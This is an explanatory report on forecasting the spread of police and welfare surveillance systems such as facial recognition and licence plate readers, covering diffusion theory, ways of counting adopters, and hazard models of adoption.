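# Forecasting the spread of AI surveillance and automation from local pilots

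## Why early local use of a system may or may not foretell wider use

Forecasting the spread of AI control systems means using the few places that already have such a system to estimate how many others will adopt it and how soon. An AI control system is one that a public body uses to watch, identify, score or make decisions about people through AI or other automated analysis. Police forces use live facial recognition, which compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist, and licence plate readers, which record the plates of passing vehicles and store them or check them against a list. Welfare agencies run automated benefit checks, which compare a claimant's declared income with tax or payroll records and flag the claims that do not match. Researchers in AI safety use the phrase "AI control" differently, to mean techniques for keeping an AI system itself from doing damage even if it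 works against its overseers.

Most of these systems start in one city or agency, often as a pilot, meaning a deployment limited in place or time that its sponsors present as a trial. Supporters and opponents both tend to treat the pilot, sometimes correctly, as a sign of what will happen elsewhere.

### The S-shaped curve

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the standard text on how new things spread, defines diffusion as communication over time among the members of a social system. The classic case is hybrid seed corn in two Iowa communities, which the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross described in 1943. Five years after the first farmers planted it, 10 percent of farmers had adopted it. Three years later, 40 percent had, and by 1941, thirteen years after the start, all but 2 of the 259 farmers had. Plotted as a running total, such figures form an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow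 at first because there are few users to learn from, fastest in the middle, when many users meet many people who have yet to decide, and slow again as the undecided run out. The curve levels off at the ceiling, the number or share of possible adopters that will ever adopt.

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2016), in *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in U.S. Law Enforcement Agencies*, surveyed US police agencies with 100 or more officers and asked when each had acquired its first licence plate reader. About 1 percent had one by 2004, 8 percent by 2006, 23 percent by 2009 and 40 percent by 2011. By mid-2014 the share was 59 percent, and growth was slowing. The figures for the early years depend on what agencies remembered. A 2007 federal survey found about 19 percent of such agencies using readers, compared with 11 percent for that year in the reconstructed figures, so the general trend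 is more reliable than the figure for any single year.

Rogers also grouped adopters by how many standard deviations their adoption date lies from the average. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent are early adopters, the next 34 percent are the early majority, the 34 percent after that are the late majority, and the last 16 percent are laggards. In the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), he describes innovators as venturesome, with enough money to absorb a failure, and early adopters as respected locals whom others consult before adopting.

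These categories are of limited use to forecasters because the percentages can be calculated only once diffusion is over. Rogers conceded that the scheme does not cover an innovation that has yet to reach everyone. Suppose twenty cities run live facial recognition. They are the first 2 percent of adopters if a thousand cities eventually use it, but 80 percent if only twenty-five do. Calling them "early adopters" in Rogers's sense therefore assumes how far the technology will spread. It is safer to use the term loosely, for any place or agency that adopts a system before most comparable ones.

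The 1983 edition makes the bolder claim that adoption is probably impossible to stop once it passes 20 or 25 percent. Rogers himself gave one reason to doubt this, which is that diffusion research has a pro-innovation bias. Researchers can study the adopters of a successful innovation, but a rejected or abandoned one leaves very little to study. Another reason is that hybrid corn was unusually profitable for the farmers who planted it. Adoption can also reverse. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) describes American cities and counties dropping the plate-reader supplier Flock Safety, years after plate readers had passed Rogers's threshold among larger police agencies.

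The classical diffusion model grew out of choices that one person could make alone, such as which seed to plant or which drug to prescribe. But a public body that adopts an AI control system chooses on behalf of the people it will watch or assess. Rogers's nearest parallel is the no-smoking ordinance, which some 2,400 American cities had adopted by 2002. Each council chose freely, and everyone in the city then had to comply. The adopters to count are therefore public bodies, and residents' resistance shows up in elections, lawsuits and budget votes.

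Organisations also adapt what they buy. Teaching material from The Open University reports the criticism that Rogers treated adoption as a yes-or-no decision about a fairly fixed product, when the choice organisations face is often less clear-cut. The use of plate readers partly supports this criticism. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2019) found in *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in US Law Enforcement Agencies* that agencies still used the readers mainly to find stolen cars but had extended their use to other investigations and security work.

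According to *Toward a new AI winter* (2026), few studies have modeled the spread of AI quantitatively. One, at a single American university, found that adoption outpaced the classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. Another, on AI patents, found that the path of AI's spread depended heavily on the incentives in each field. A forecaster can therefore assume an S-shaped adoption curve with some confidence, but needs evidence closer to the case to estimate its slope.

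### Why some places go first

Need explains surprisingly little about which police agencies have licence plate readers. Lum and colleagues found no significant difference in violent or property crime rates between agencies with and without them. A 2017 survey by Hendrix and colleagues, summarised by the Illinois criminal justice research agency ICJIA, found few links between the policing strategies departments said they followed and the technologies they had acquired. Plate readers were a partial exception, since they were associated with predictive policing, the use of data to anticipate where crime will occur.

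Size and money matter more. Agencies with readers averaged 646 officers, compared with 282 at agencies without them, although budgets per officer did not differ significantly. Federal grants paid for the first readers at 40 percent of the agencies that had them, and state funds did at another 21 percent. Among agencies without readers, 57 percent gave cost as an important reason, while 11 percent cited privacy or civil liberties and 7 percent cited a lack of support from citizens. The police agencies reported these reasons themselves in 2014, and residents might have answered differently.

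The law can keep a place from adopting a system even when it has the money. Rogers calls a decision contingent when it can be made only after an earlier one. For example, a police force may be able to buy a system only after a legislature or council has allowed it. A change in the law can then lead to many purchases at once, which a forecast based on adoption in earlier years would miss.

Police leaders and suppliers do much of the persuading that leads agencies to adopt a system. In October 2007 the International Association of Chiefs of Police passed a resolution in favour of buying licence plate readers with federal funds, and Lum and colleagues name word of mouth between agencies, along with funding, as a main cause of the spread. Companies have long seen policing as a market, as ICJIA observes, and work to get new products into use quickly. A cluster of early users may simply reflect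 where a company focused its sales efforts.

### Four kinds of early deployment

Ten cities with the same system can be strong evidence of wider demand or almost none, depending on how the system got there.

When a ministry or national police command orders a trial and picks the sites, the sites have little say. The trial is therefore evidence of what the ministry or command intends. Wider use depends on its later decision to extend the system or drop it, so a trial at five sites may lead to use at five hundred or none, with little in between. China's social credit pilots, in which selected cities tried out ways of rating conduct, were trials of this kind. Rogers found that decisions by an authority generally produce the fastest adoption, though the people who must carry them out may work around them. Such decisions can also be reversed quickly. A federal law of 1974 required that new American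 cars not start until the driver and front-seat passenger had fastened their seat belts, but the public reaction was so hostile that Congress reversed it after about a year.

A local purchase is better evidence of demand, because a council or police chief has weighed the system against other uses of the money. Similar places face a similar choice and can ask the buyer how it went. Of the four, this case is closest to the Iowa farmers, and an S-curve makes most sense for it. A purchase funded by a grant is weaker evidence. A summary of RAND Corporation research, *License plate readers are important police tool, but hurdles remain, study finds* (2014), warned that grant funding is inconsistent and that agencies would face hard choices about maintaining the readers bought with it. Buying with a grant shows that a department will accept the system, but whether it will pay for the system becomes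 clear only when the grant ends.

A supplier's free trial is much weaker evidence that a system will spread. Police can receive new products at no cost, and ICJIA gives the example of plate readers temporarily installed on squad cars. The supplier may have chosen the place for publicity, or because the chief was friendly. A paid contract at the end of the trial would be stronger evidence. A free trial is still some evidence, because innovations that people can test on a small scale tend to spread faster. The typical Iowa farmer, for example, started with about an acre of hybrid corn and took three or four years to plant the whole crop with it.

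An emergency measure follows a shock such as a terrorist attack, a riot or an epidemic. The places that adopt it may have only the shock in common, and whether others follow depends on whether the shock reaches them too and whether the emergency powers lapse. Body-worn police cameras are a similar case, though not a true emergency measure. Lum and colleagues attribute the cameras' rapid spread in the United States almost entirely to pressure from citizens and governments after police shootings and deaths in custody, at a time when only a handful of studies had examined their effects. Under such pressure, many places adopt at the same time without waiting to learn from one another, so the number of adopters can jump early instead of rising slowly as it does at the start of an S-curve.

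A deployment can also change from one kind to another. When a free trial leads to a paid contract, it becomes a local purchase, and the contract date is then more informative than the camera installation date.

### What a forecast may be about

Forecasting a system's spread involves at least four questions: whether it will spread beyond the first places at all, how many places it will reach, how fast it will reach them, and how heavily each will use it. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

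By 2014 plate readers had clearly spread among larger American agencies, where the share using them had roughly tripled in seven years. But how widespread they were depends on which agencies are counted. In 2009, when over a third of agencies with 100 or more officers had readers, only 3.7 percent of smaller ones did. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (2022) reports that only 684 local departments, almost 6 percent of the total, had 100 or more officers. Those departments employed 62 percent of all full-time local officers, so a system can reach most of the country's police while most departments go without it. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology*, every police department serving more than a million residents used readers.

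Forecasters most easily overlook how heavily agencies will use a system. Agencies in the 2014 survey had started with an average of about three plate readers and had reached about eight. Three-quarters had seven or fewer, and about 11 percent of all readers were out of service. Someone in 2007 could have correctly predicted that most large agencies would have plate readers by 2014, but would almost certainly have been wrong to predict that those agencies would be recording most car journeys by then. Counting the agencies that had adopted readers would not have revealed that error.

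### Two opposite errors

The first places to deploy a system can be a poor guide to later ones. Across many studies, Rogers found that earlier adopters tend to be larger and richer than later ones, so their experience may not carry over to places with less money and fewer staff. Early adopters can also be unusual in ways that stop others from copying them. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, which had two hundred families, a two-year public health campaign persuaded only eleven housewives to boil their drinking water. Rogers profiles one who came from a highland family and was still an outsider after years in the village. She took up the practice partly to win the health worker's approval. Another boiled water because she was ill and local custom reserved boiled water for the sick. The neighbours would not follow either woman's example, and the practice spread no further.

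The opposite error is to dismiss the first places to adopt a system as exceptions. In 1933 nine in ten Iowa farmers still did without hybrid corn, and those who used it had bigger farms and more schooling, so they could have looked like exceptions. Yet adoption quadrupled within three years. Slow spread can lead to the same mistake. In 1601 an English captain gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. Policing has had long delays too. ITIF's *Police Tech* (2023), from a think tank that favours wider use of technology, cites a 1967 presidential commission, which said that many police departments could have had the equipment they were then using 30 or 40 years sooner.

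Good results in a pilot do not settle whether forecasters are more likely to overestimate or underestimate its spread. Citrus juice worked against scurvy but took nearly two centuries to spread through the British navy. Licence plate readers reached most large police agencies within about a decade, although Lum and colleagues judged that the only two randomised experiments on their use gave mixed indications at best about their effect on crime. It matters more whether the conditions that led the first places to adopt a system, such as a grant, a permissive law or a determined police chief, exist or will soon exist elsewhere.

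To judge whether early local use of a system will spread, an analyst works through several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The analyst first defines what counts as adoption, by whom and by what date, and counts the places that qualify. The next step is to work out why those places went first and which others share their reasons. The analyst then corrects the pilot results for favourable sites and for extra money or staff that a general rollout would lack. With the count and a plausible ceiling on adoption, the analyst can fit a growth curve and then allow for places that stop using the system. If a single national decision could override the curve, the analyst needs to forecast that decision separately. Automated decisions in welfare agencies often depend on such central choices, so they test the method differently from police cameras. Live facial recognition in England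 and Wales can serve as a worked example of all the steps.

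## Defining the forecast and counting adopters

A forecaster fixes five things in advance: the system, the population of possible adopters, the threshold an agency must cross to count as an adopter, the date, and the source used to settle the question. Otherwise, two honest people could disagree about the outcome even after the event. If the forecast were only that facial recognition would spread through American policing by 2030, one might say it had come true because hundreds of departments compare suspects' photographs with a database of mugshots, while the other might say it had not because few departments run live facial recognition on street cameras.

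### A question with an answer

For American police, a federal survey supplies most of these. Every few years the Justice Department's statisticians question police agencies about their staff, rules and equipment. The form for the 2024 round, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey* (2024), has a yes-or-no box for whether the agency used facial recognition "on a regular basis" as of 31 December 2024. A companion document, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 LEMAS Part B* (2024), defines the population as general-purpose agencies with the equivalent of at least one full-time officer. Park police, federal agencies and sheriffs' offices that only run jails and courts fall outside it. With these parts, the vague question becomes:

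> What percentage of US local police departments serving 100,000 or more residents will report regularly using facial recognition in the first federal police survey after the 2024 round, according to figures the Bureau of Justice Statistics publishes by the end of 2031?

A forecaster can estimate the share and give a range, or choose a threshold such as 50 percent and give the probability that the share will exceed it.

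The new question is still ambiguous. The form has only the words "facial recognition", so a yes could mean live cameras or searches of stored photographs. A forecast about live facial recognition needs a different source. Agencies also decide for themselves what counts as "regular", so a department that runs one search a month could tick either box.

The forecaster also needs rules for outcomes that are hard to score. The survey runs irregularly, with six years between the 2007 and 2013 rounds, and the Bureau might reword its question or publish late. The forecaster should state beforehand that the forecast is void if either happens, since otherwise a missing table might be counted as a "no". Police departments also close. Reaves (2015), in *Local Police Departments, 2013*, notes that 26 of the 2,353 local departments selected for the 2013 round had closed since the 2008 census that supplied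 the list.

The source chosen to settle a forecast can stop being published before the forecast date. Virginia required its police to publish their use of facial recognition every April, but only until 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). Unless legislators extended the requirement, nobody could use those reports to settle a forecast about 2028.

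### What it means to have a system

The lowest level of adoption is a commitment on paper, such as a signed contract, a grant or a policy. The Atlas of Surveillance, a database that digital rights campaigners maintain, lists the police of Vernon, California, under body-worn cameras because they received a $54,000 grant for 45 cameras. Its entry for the Humboldt State University police is based on a camera policy from 2020. Neither the grant nor the policy establishes that officers wore cameras.

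At the next level, the agency has a working system. The Virginia State Police had facial recognition software from DataWorks Plus but reported no use of it in 2022, 2023 or 2024 and gave it up in March 2024. They would appear in a 2023 count of agencies that had the software but not in a count of agencies that used it. Another Virginia department told the state that it had cameras throughout the town but had not set up facial recognition on them.

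The federal form is meant to capture routine use, a level of adoption that is hard to verify because agencies keep poor records. Lum and colleagues found that plate reader use was highly discretionary and that agencies seldom tracked it. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how often police use the readers for each purpose.

Sharing lets an agency use a system it never bought, and a count of buyers would miss much of this use. The Vernon police have access to Los Angeles County's regional facial recognition system. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration runs a network that links its own plate readers with those of other federal, state, local and tribal agencies.

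The highest level is a decision that would not have happened without the system, such as a stop, an arrest or a refused benefit. Virginia's reporting law came close to measuring this. It required departments to post how many searches they ran, how many returned possible candidates, how often an examiner offered a lead, and how many cases closed because of a lead. An analyst could have used those four numbers to distinguish departments that had only tried the software from those whose detectives relied on it.

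Which level of adoption to count depends on the forecast's purpose. It makes sense to count contracts when forecasting suppliers' sales, and routine users when forecasting how many people the police will search for. Contracts are also useful as a warning because they come earlier and are easier to date. But a forecaster who starts by counting contracts needs to count contracts on the closing date too, because switching to routine users would make adoption appear to fall when nothing had changed.

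### Choosing the denominator

In 2013, 17 percent of American local police departments used licence plate readers. Using the same survey, an analyst could also truthfully report 57, 61 or 79 percent.

The differences come from the denominator. Reaves gives the number of departments and officers in nine population bands, and the share of departments in each band that had readers. The four bands for places with 100,000 or more residents contain 16, 36, 53 and 224 departments, of which 93, 77, 87 and 77 percent, respectively, had readers. Multiplying and adding gives about 261 of 329 departments, or 79 percent. The same calculation over all nine bands gives about 2,100 of 12,326.

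| Denominator, 2013 | Size of group | Share with plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| All local police departments | 12,326 departments | 17% |
| Departments serving 25,000 or more | 1,653 departments | 57% |
| Departments serving 100,000 or more | 329 departments | 79% |
| Officers in all local departments | 477,317 officers | about 61% work for a department with readers |

The last row multiplies each band's share by its number of officers instead of its number of departments. This assumes that the departments with readers are of average size for their band. If they are larger, the true figure is above 61 percent.

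The choice between counting departments and counting officers matters even more for a forecast than for a description. Suppose that after 2013 every department serving 25,000 or more residents had acquired readers and no smaller department had. The share of all departments with readers would have risen only from 17 to 23 percent, as if adoption had stalled, while the share of officers working for a department with readers would have risen from 61 to 79 percent. About 8,000 of the roughly 10,200 departments without readers served fewer than 10,000 people, so a forecast for all departments is mostly about small towns.

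Residents would often be a better denominator than officers, because the public wants to know how many people live under a system. But police jurisdictions overlap. A city's residents may also come under a county sheriff, so adding up each agency's population counts some people twice. Plate readers also record commuters and visitors, who may live in towns without readers.

An adoption figure can mislead when it is quoted without the group it describes, as the best-known survey of plate readers shows. Lum and colleagues found readers in at least two-thirds of American police agencies with 100 or more officers, more than three times the share ten years earlier. The result applies to large agencies in the 2010s, and few departments are that large. Among departments serving fewer than 2,500 people, which made up 39 percent of all local departments in 2013, just 6 percent had readers that year.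 The growth rate could not have continued in large agencies, because a share that has reached two-thirds can grow by at most another 50 percent, and it can't be applied to small agencies, because Lum and colleagues did not survey them.

Newer national figures are skewed in the same way when writers quote only the numbers for the largest agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the 2020 federal survey, nearly 90 percent of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies used plate readers. The 2024 survey should provide newer counts for both plate readers and facial recognition.

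### Surveys and the people who answer them

In 2011 the Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation of police leaders, surveyed hundreds of departments. Of those that replied, 71 percent had plate readers, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The federal figure for 2013 was 17 percent, but the two surveys covered different mixes of departments, so the lower figure does not show that police had given up their readers. Federal statisticians included the smallest departments in their sample and weighted the answers to match the whole country. The Forum's figure described only the departments that replied, and it is close to the federal figure for departments serving 100,000 or more people. The ACLU adds that a foundation connected to Motorola, a maker of plate readers, helped pay for the Forum's report. That is a reason for caution, though the mix of departments could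 explain the gap on its own.

A representative survey is the best single source for a national share, but it can include few responses from small agencies, which make up most of the total. In the 2013 survey, only 30 departments with one officer or none replied, and each represented about 45 others. One mistaken "yes" from these departments would have added about 45 departments to the national estimate. The national figure of 17 percent still had a small sampling error, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 19 percent.

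The count of adopters also depends on who answers the survey. In *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use*, Horner, Walthall and colleagues (2025) surveyed local government officials and police leaders across the state in spring 2024. Among local governments that pay for policing, directly or through a contract, 3 percent reported that their police already used facial recognition, and 44 percent did not know. Among police chiefs and sheriffs, 10 percent reported using it.

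Police leaders presumably know their own equipment better than the officials do, but that may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups answered for different units. One sheriff may police several townships under contract, so the same agency can be counted once in the police figures and several times in the officials' figures.

The 44 percent figure for "don't know" is also ambiguous. CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using facial recognition technology* shows that officials answered a single question about whether their police already used the technology and, if not, how likely they were to use it soon. Some who chose "don't know" may have been sure that their police had no such system and unsure only about the future. Leaving them out raises the share with facial recognition from 3 to about 5 percent, and counting them all as users would raise it to 47 percent. The true share is probably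 much nearer the bottom of that range, but quoting 3 percent as the rate of use treats every "don't know" as a "no". In townships 58 percent of officials did not know, compared with 26 percent in cities.

This kind of survey is more useful when repeated. Horner and colleagues could compare their 2024 results with answers from 2015. Over that period, the share of these governments reporting body cameras rose from 23 to 77 percent, and the share reporting drones rose from 3 to 31 percent. If officials misjudge their police in much the same way each time, the change is more reliable than either year's figure. Stated plans deserve less weight than reported use. Among Michigan police leaders, 26 percent already had plate readers and another 40 percent expected to adopt them "in the near future", with no date given. Adding the two figures to forecast 66 percent adoption would assume that every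 plan gets its funding.

### Mandatory reports and information requests

From 2023, Virginia allowed local police to use facial recognition if they followed a written policy, and required them to publish detailed figures each year. This should have produced a nearly perfect count of adopters, but when the Department of Criminal Justice Services gathered the reports for 2023 and 2024, no department had reported any use.

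Officials then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments to find out why, and got usable answers from 154. Three of these had used facial recognition. Two had lawfully withheld their figures because publishing them could have harmed continuing investigations, and the third did not know that it had to report. The survey supports the broad conclusion that facial recognition was rare among Virginia's police, but it also shows that an empty register does not prove that nobody uses a system. If all 45 departments without a usable answer had used it, the share would be 24 percent of those surveyed, though nothing in the other answers suggests anything so high.

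The report also shows why a forecaster should check a summary against the tables. According to the summary, 132 departments would probably not consider facial recognition within the next 24 months. In the detailed results, 132 is the number that had not considered it in the past. Of those, 106 ruled it out for the next 24 months and 26 said they might look into it. A forecaster who relied on the summary would overstate firm refusals by about a quarter.

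Public inventories may also count applications rather than adopters. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI, a single agency, listed 50 AI applications for 2025, up from 19 in 2024. The total can rise because the FBI bought more systems or because staff described existing ones in more detail. The Justice Department also acknowledges that it withheld some information.

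Where agencies have no duty to publish, researchers can request records under freedom of information laws. In July 2012, ACLU affiliates sent 587 requests about plate readers to local police departments and state agencies. By the time the ACLU published *You Are Being Tracked* (2013), 293 agencies had responded and 294 had not. The replies ran to more than 26,000 pages and gave much more detail than a tick-box survey could. But a department may not reply because it has no readers, because it lacks staff to answer, or because it would rather not discuss them. An analyst who counts every department that didn't reply as a non-adopter will get too low a figure. Assuming that those departments adopted readers at the same rate as the ones that replied could produce an error in either direction.

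### Campaigners' and suppliers' lists

Campaigners' databases are useful for finding named examples but poor for measuring growth. They include only what somebody has looked for and found, so a town with an active newspaper or a persistent local activist is more likely to appear. When volunteers search harder, the number of entries rises even if no agency has bought anything. The Atlas also has entries for grants, policies, working cameras and access to another agency's system, which are different levels of adoption, so anyone using it to count adopters has to read the descriptions and sort them first.

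Lists of a supplier's users can also include agencies that deny having the product. Reason (2021) describes one such agency, the police department in Chino Valley, Arizona, which appeared on a list of users of Clearview AI, a seller of facial recognition searches. The police chief, Charles Wynn, told BuzzFeed that the department had no such software and that he had double-checked with his investigators. When the department needed a search, it sent the case to the state police or to a regional intelligence network.

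If Wynn was right, the list included a department that was not a Clearview user. That department could still get faces searched, which a count of software owners would miss. Reason points out more broadly that many small departments use larger agencies' systems, so such a list can include departments that don't use the software themselves and omit others that have access through another agency. Suppliers also have a commercial interest in reporting a large number, and may count free trials or dormant accounts. Before using a supplier's total, a forecaster should find out whether it covers only paying agencies.

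### What purchases reveal

Purchase records are especially useful because officials write them for bidders, not for researchers or critics. The online magazine ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020 for its study of surveillance in China. The notices named the buyers, equipment, winning companies and prices, and many also gave officials' reasons for wanting the equipment. A 2019 plan for 300 facial recognition cameras in the town of Xiqiao listed the restaurants, kindergartens, bus stations and cinemas whose doors the cameras would cover.

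ChinaFile found that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of all counties in China, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. Only one winning-bid notice from 2009 contained the phrase "human face", compared with about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019. These numbers are strong evidence that demand was growing and geographically broad. Few surveys could have shown this, because officials in China have little reason to answer candidly.

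The 998 counties are those that bought something in a single year, so these figures are not adoption rates. A county that equipped itself in 2018 and bought nothing in 2019 is missing, while one making its sixth purchase is included. Xiqiao made at least six purchases between 2006 and 2019. An analyst would need the date of each county's first purchase to draw a growth curve. The category is also very wide. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. Yet searching the notices for special cameras will miss some systems, because software can add facial recognition to ordinary cameras with sharp enough images. The same problem arises with plate readers in the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new device but as little as $50 per camera for software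 on existing ones, so a search for large contracts could easily miss the software purchases.

ChinaFile warned that what officials propose or buy is an unreliable guide to what they install and how well they use it. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, which had documented purchases for a police data system, told the magazine that researchers knew much less about whether the authorities had connected the parts. The gaps in the records may not be random. ChinaFile collected few notices from Xinjiang, China's most heavily surveilled region, and thought it likely that officials had removed some or never posted them. An analyst who ranked provinces by number of notices could therefore place Xinjiang near the bottom.

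### Counting those that stop

Most of these sources record adoption better than abandonment. *Prevalence and Predictors of Surveillance Cameras in Law Enforcement* (Schuck, 2017) used data from more than 2,500 agencies to study in-car and mobile cameras. Adoption was uneven, and over time agencies abandoned the technology as well as adopting it.

Suppose that 30 of a state's 100 departments use a system, and that over the next two years 10 others start using it and 8 of the original users stop. The number of current users rises only from 30 to 32, which suggests the system has almost stopped spreading, but the number of departments that have ever used it grows by a third, from 30 to 40. Procurement notices count departments that have ever used a system, because agencies don't need to invite bids to stop using one. Trackers of cancelled plate reader contracts list only the agencies that leave,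 so they miss new adopters. Even good surveys can hide the turnover if an analyst compares only their totals. To count the 10 departments that started and the 8 that stopped, the analyst has to follow the same departments from one survey to the next.

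## Finding out why the first places adopted and which may follow

A dated list of adopters is of little use for forecasting unless the analyst knows why those places adopted. If a city bought facial recognition in response to a riot, the next buyers are likely to be other cities that have riots. If it bought the system because a larger city nearby had one, the next buyers may be its own neighbours, even if they have had no riots.

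### Conditions at home and examples next door

Political scientists divide the causes of adoption into conditions inside a place, such as its wealth, its laws or a coming election, and influence from places that have already adopted. Some researchers use the word "diffusion" only for spread by influence, and the review *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence. In that narrow sense, two cities that buy cameras for separate reasons are not an example of diffusion, even though both add to the count of adopters.

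Researchers mostly tested the two families separately until *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) combined them in one model of why American states started lotteries. New Hampshire was first, in 1964, and 27 states had started one by the end of 1986. Berry and Berry treated a budget shortfall and an approaching election as motives, and low incomes and a large fundamentalist population as obstacles. A lottery in a neighbouring state could show officials what to expect, and it could also put pressure on them because their residents could cross the border to buy tickets.

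Both families mattered. For a state with average finances, income and religious make-up, the predicted chance of adopting a lottery in a year when it elected a governor was 1.3 percent if no neighbour had one, 4.2 percent if two did and 23.4 percent if six did. In the year after an election, the chance was only 0.1 percent with none and 6.5 percent with six. An analyst who counted neighbours but ignored the election calendar could be wrong by a factor of more than three. The evidence on budgets was weaker. Berry and Berry counted it as support for their theory, but the estimate fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007* covered a longer period and again found that fiscal, political and regional factors mattered, along with the social acceptance of lotteries.

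### Four channels between cities, and two more for surveillance

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four ways one government's choice can affect another's. They studied restrictions on smoking in government buildings and restaurants, and on young people's access to tobacco, in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

In learning, officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded. In competition, they consider what they might gain from nearby places or lose to them. A town considering a smoking ban, for example, might lose diners to a town that still allows smoking. In imitation, they copy a place because of its standing, with little thought about results. In coercion, a state or national government forbids a policy, requires it or ties money to it.

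Shipan and Volden first tested each channel alone and then put all four into one model. The table gives the change in the odds of adoption (the chance that a city adopts in a given year divided by the chance that it does not). The last column converts their estimates into percentages.

| Channel | What changes | Odds, channel tested alone | Odds, all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Other cities' laws cover 10 more percent of the state's population | 49% higher | 38% higher |
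| Competition | Many more people nearby live without such a law (one standard deviation) | 33% lower | 26% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest larger city has the law | About three times as high | 58% higher |
| Coercion | The state has its own law | 26% lower | 29% lower |
| Coercion | The state bars local laws | 94% lower | 94% lower |

The estimate for imitation shrank most in the combined model, because much of what had looked like copying the nearest larger city was learning from cities across the state. Imitation was also shorter-lived than learning or competition. When Shipan and Volden used neighbours' laws from two years earlier, the estimate for imitation fell by nearly half, while the other two fell by less than a quarter. A larger neighbour's law raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent for a city of 50,000 and by 34 percent for a city of 500,000, and had no effect at about 1.2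 million. If police technology spreads in a similar way, a big city's purchase is most useful for predicting what the smaller cities around it will do, and mainly in the first year or two.

A summary of this research, the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, reports that policies adopted by imitation tended to be short-lived. The paper itself reports instead that the influence of imitation faded. Shipan and Volden dropped each city from the data once it had adopted a law, so they could not have measured how long the law lasted.

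Their measure of learning needs care when applied to surveillance. It counts the people living under a policy, which indicates the opportunity to learn but not whether anyone examined the results. They defended this on the grounds that cities rarely repealed smoking laws and that health research had found the laws effective. The evidence on plate readers is much less settled. A police chief who sees fifty other departments using them may learn only that buying them is politically safe, though that could be enough to lead the chief to buy them.

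Coercion can also produce misleading bursts of adoption. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which barred new local smoking rules but left three months before the bar took effect. Localities passed 89 rules in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before. A growth curve fitted to that period would have forecast rapid growth just as the law was about to stop it. A city council that expects its state to ban purchases of facial recognition might likewise rush to buy it.

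City policies can also influence state policies. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether city laws make a state law more likely by building momentum, or less likely by relieving the pressure for one. According to the Ford School's summary, city smoking policies made state ones more likely in states with professional legislatures and strong health advocacy networks.

For AI control systems, an analyst should also treat suppliers as a channel of spread, since a sales campaign can produce a cluster of users that looks like neighbours copying each other. Contract records that name the supplier and the date would help distinguish the two. A price cut, by contrast, makes adoption more likely everywhere at once. In *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) links the growing use of AI surveillance to falling costs, and expects its effects to depend on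 the global market, domestic politics and efforts to set international norms.

Adoption also spreads through shared databases. Shipan and Volden note that governments have more reason to adopt a policy when everyone gains from uniform infrastructure, as with a plate reader network. Each town that joins adds records that the other members can search, which makes the network more useful to the next town. But sharing can reduce purchases, because a department can send its cases to another agency, as the Chino Valley police did. The analyst therefore needs to know whether a department must contribute cameras to search a database or can search it for free.

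### A model of the yearly chance of adopting

The usual way to combine these causes is a discrete-time hazard model. The adoption hazard is the chance that a place which has not yet adopted does so in the next period, usually a year. A common form of the model is:

> ln[ h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t)) ] = a(t) + b·X(i,t) + c·N(i,t−1)

- *i* is a place and *t* is a year.
- *h(i,t)* is the adoption hazard of place *i* in year *t*.
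- *ln* is the natural logarithm, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of adopting.
- *a(t)* is the part of the log-odds that all places share in year *t*, which would include a national scandal or a general fall in prices.
- *X(i,t)* is a local trait, such as population or whether the law allows the system, and *b* is the weight of that trait. With several traits, each has its own weight and the model adds up the products.
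- *N(i,t−1)* is the share of the place's neighbours that had adopted by the end of the previous year, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the weight of their example.

Shipan and Volden used this logarithmic form. Berry and Berry used the closely related probit model and counted the neighbours that had adopted rather than using the share, although the share gave similar results.

The data have one row per place per year until the place adopts and leaves the "risk set" of places that could still adopt. Only about 3 percent of the 901 rows in the lottery study's main set of predictions were adoptions. The other rows are useful because they show the conditions under which states did not adopt. Modeling whether places later abandon a system requires a separate exit hazard.

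A yearly hazard adds up more slowly than people often expect. Suppose 100 cities each have a 5 percent chance of adopting a system every year. About five adopt in the first year, and slightly fewer in the second because only about 95 remain. After five years, 77 percent (0.95 to the fifth power) are still without the system and 23 percent have adopted it. With a 10 percent hazard, 41 percent have adopted after five years.

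The neighbours' term alone can raise a city's hazard from 5 to 10 percent. A hazard of 5 percent means odds of 0.05 to 0.95, or about 0.053. If *c* is 1.5 and half of the city's neighbours adopt, its log-odds rise by 0.75. This multiplies its odds by about 2.1, to about 0.111, which is a hazard of 10 percent.

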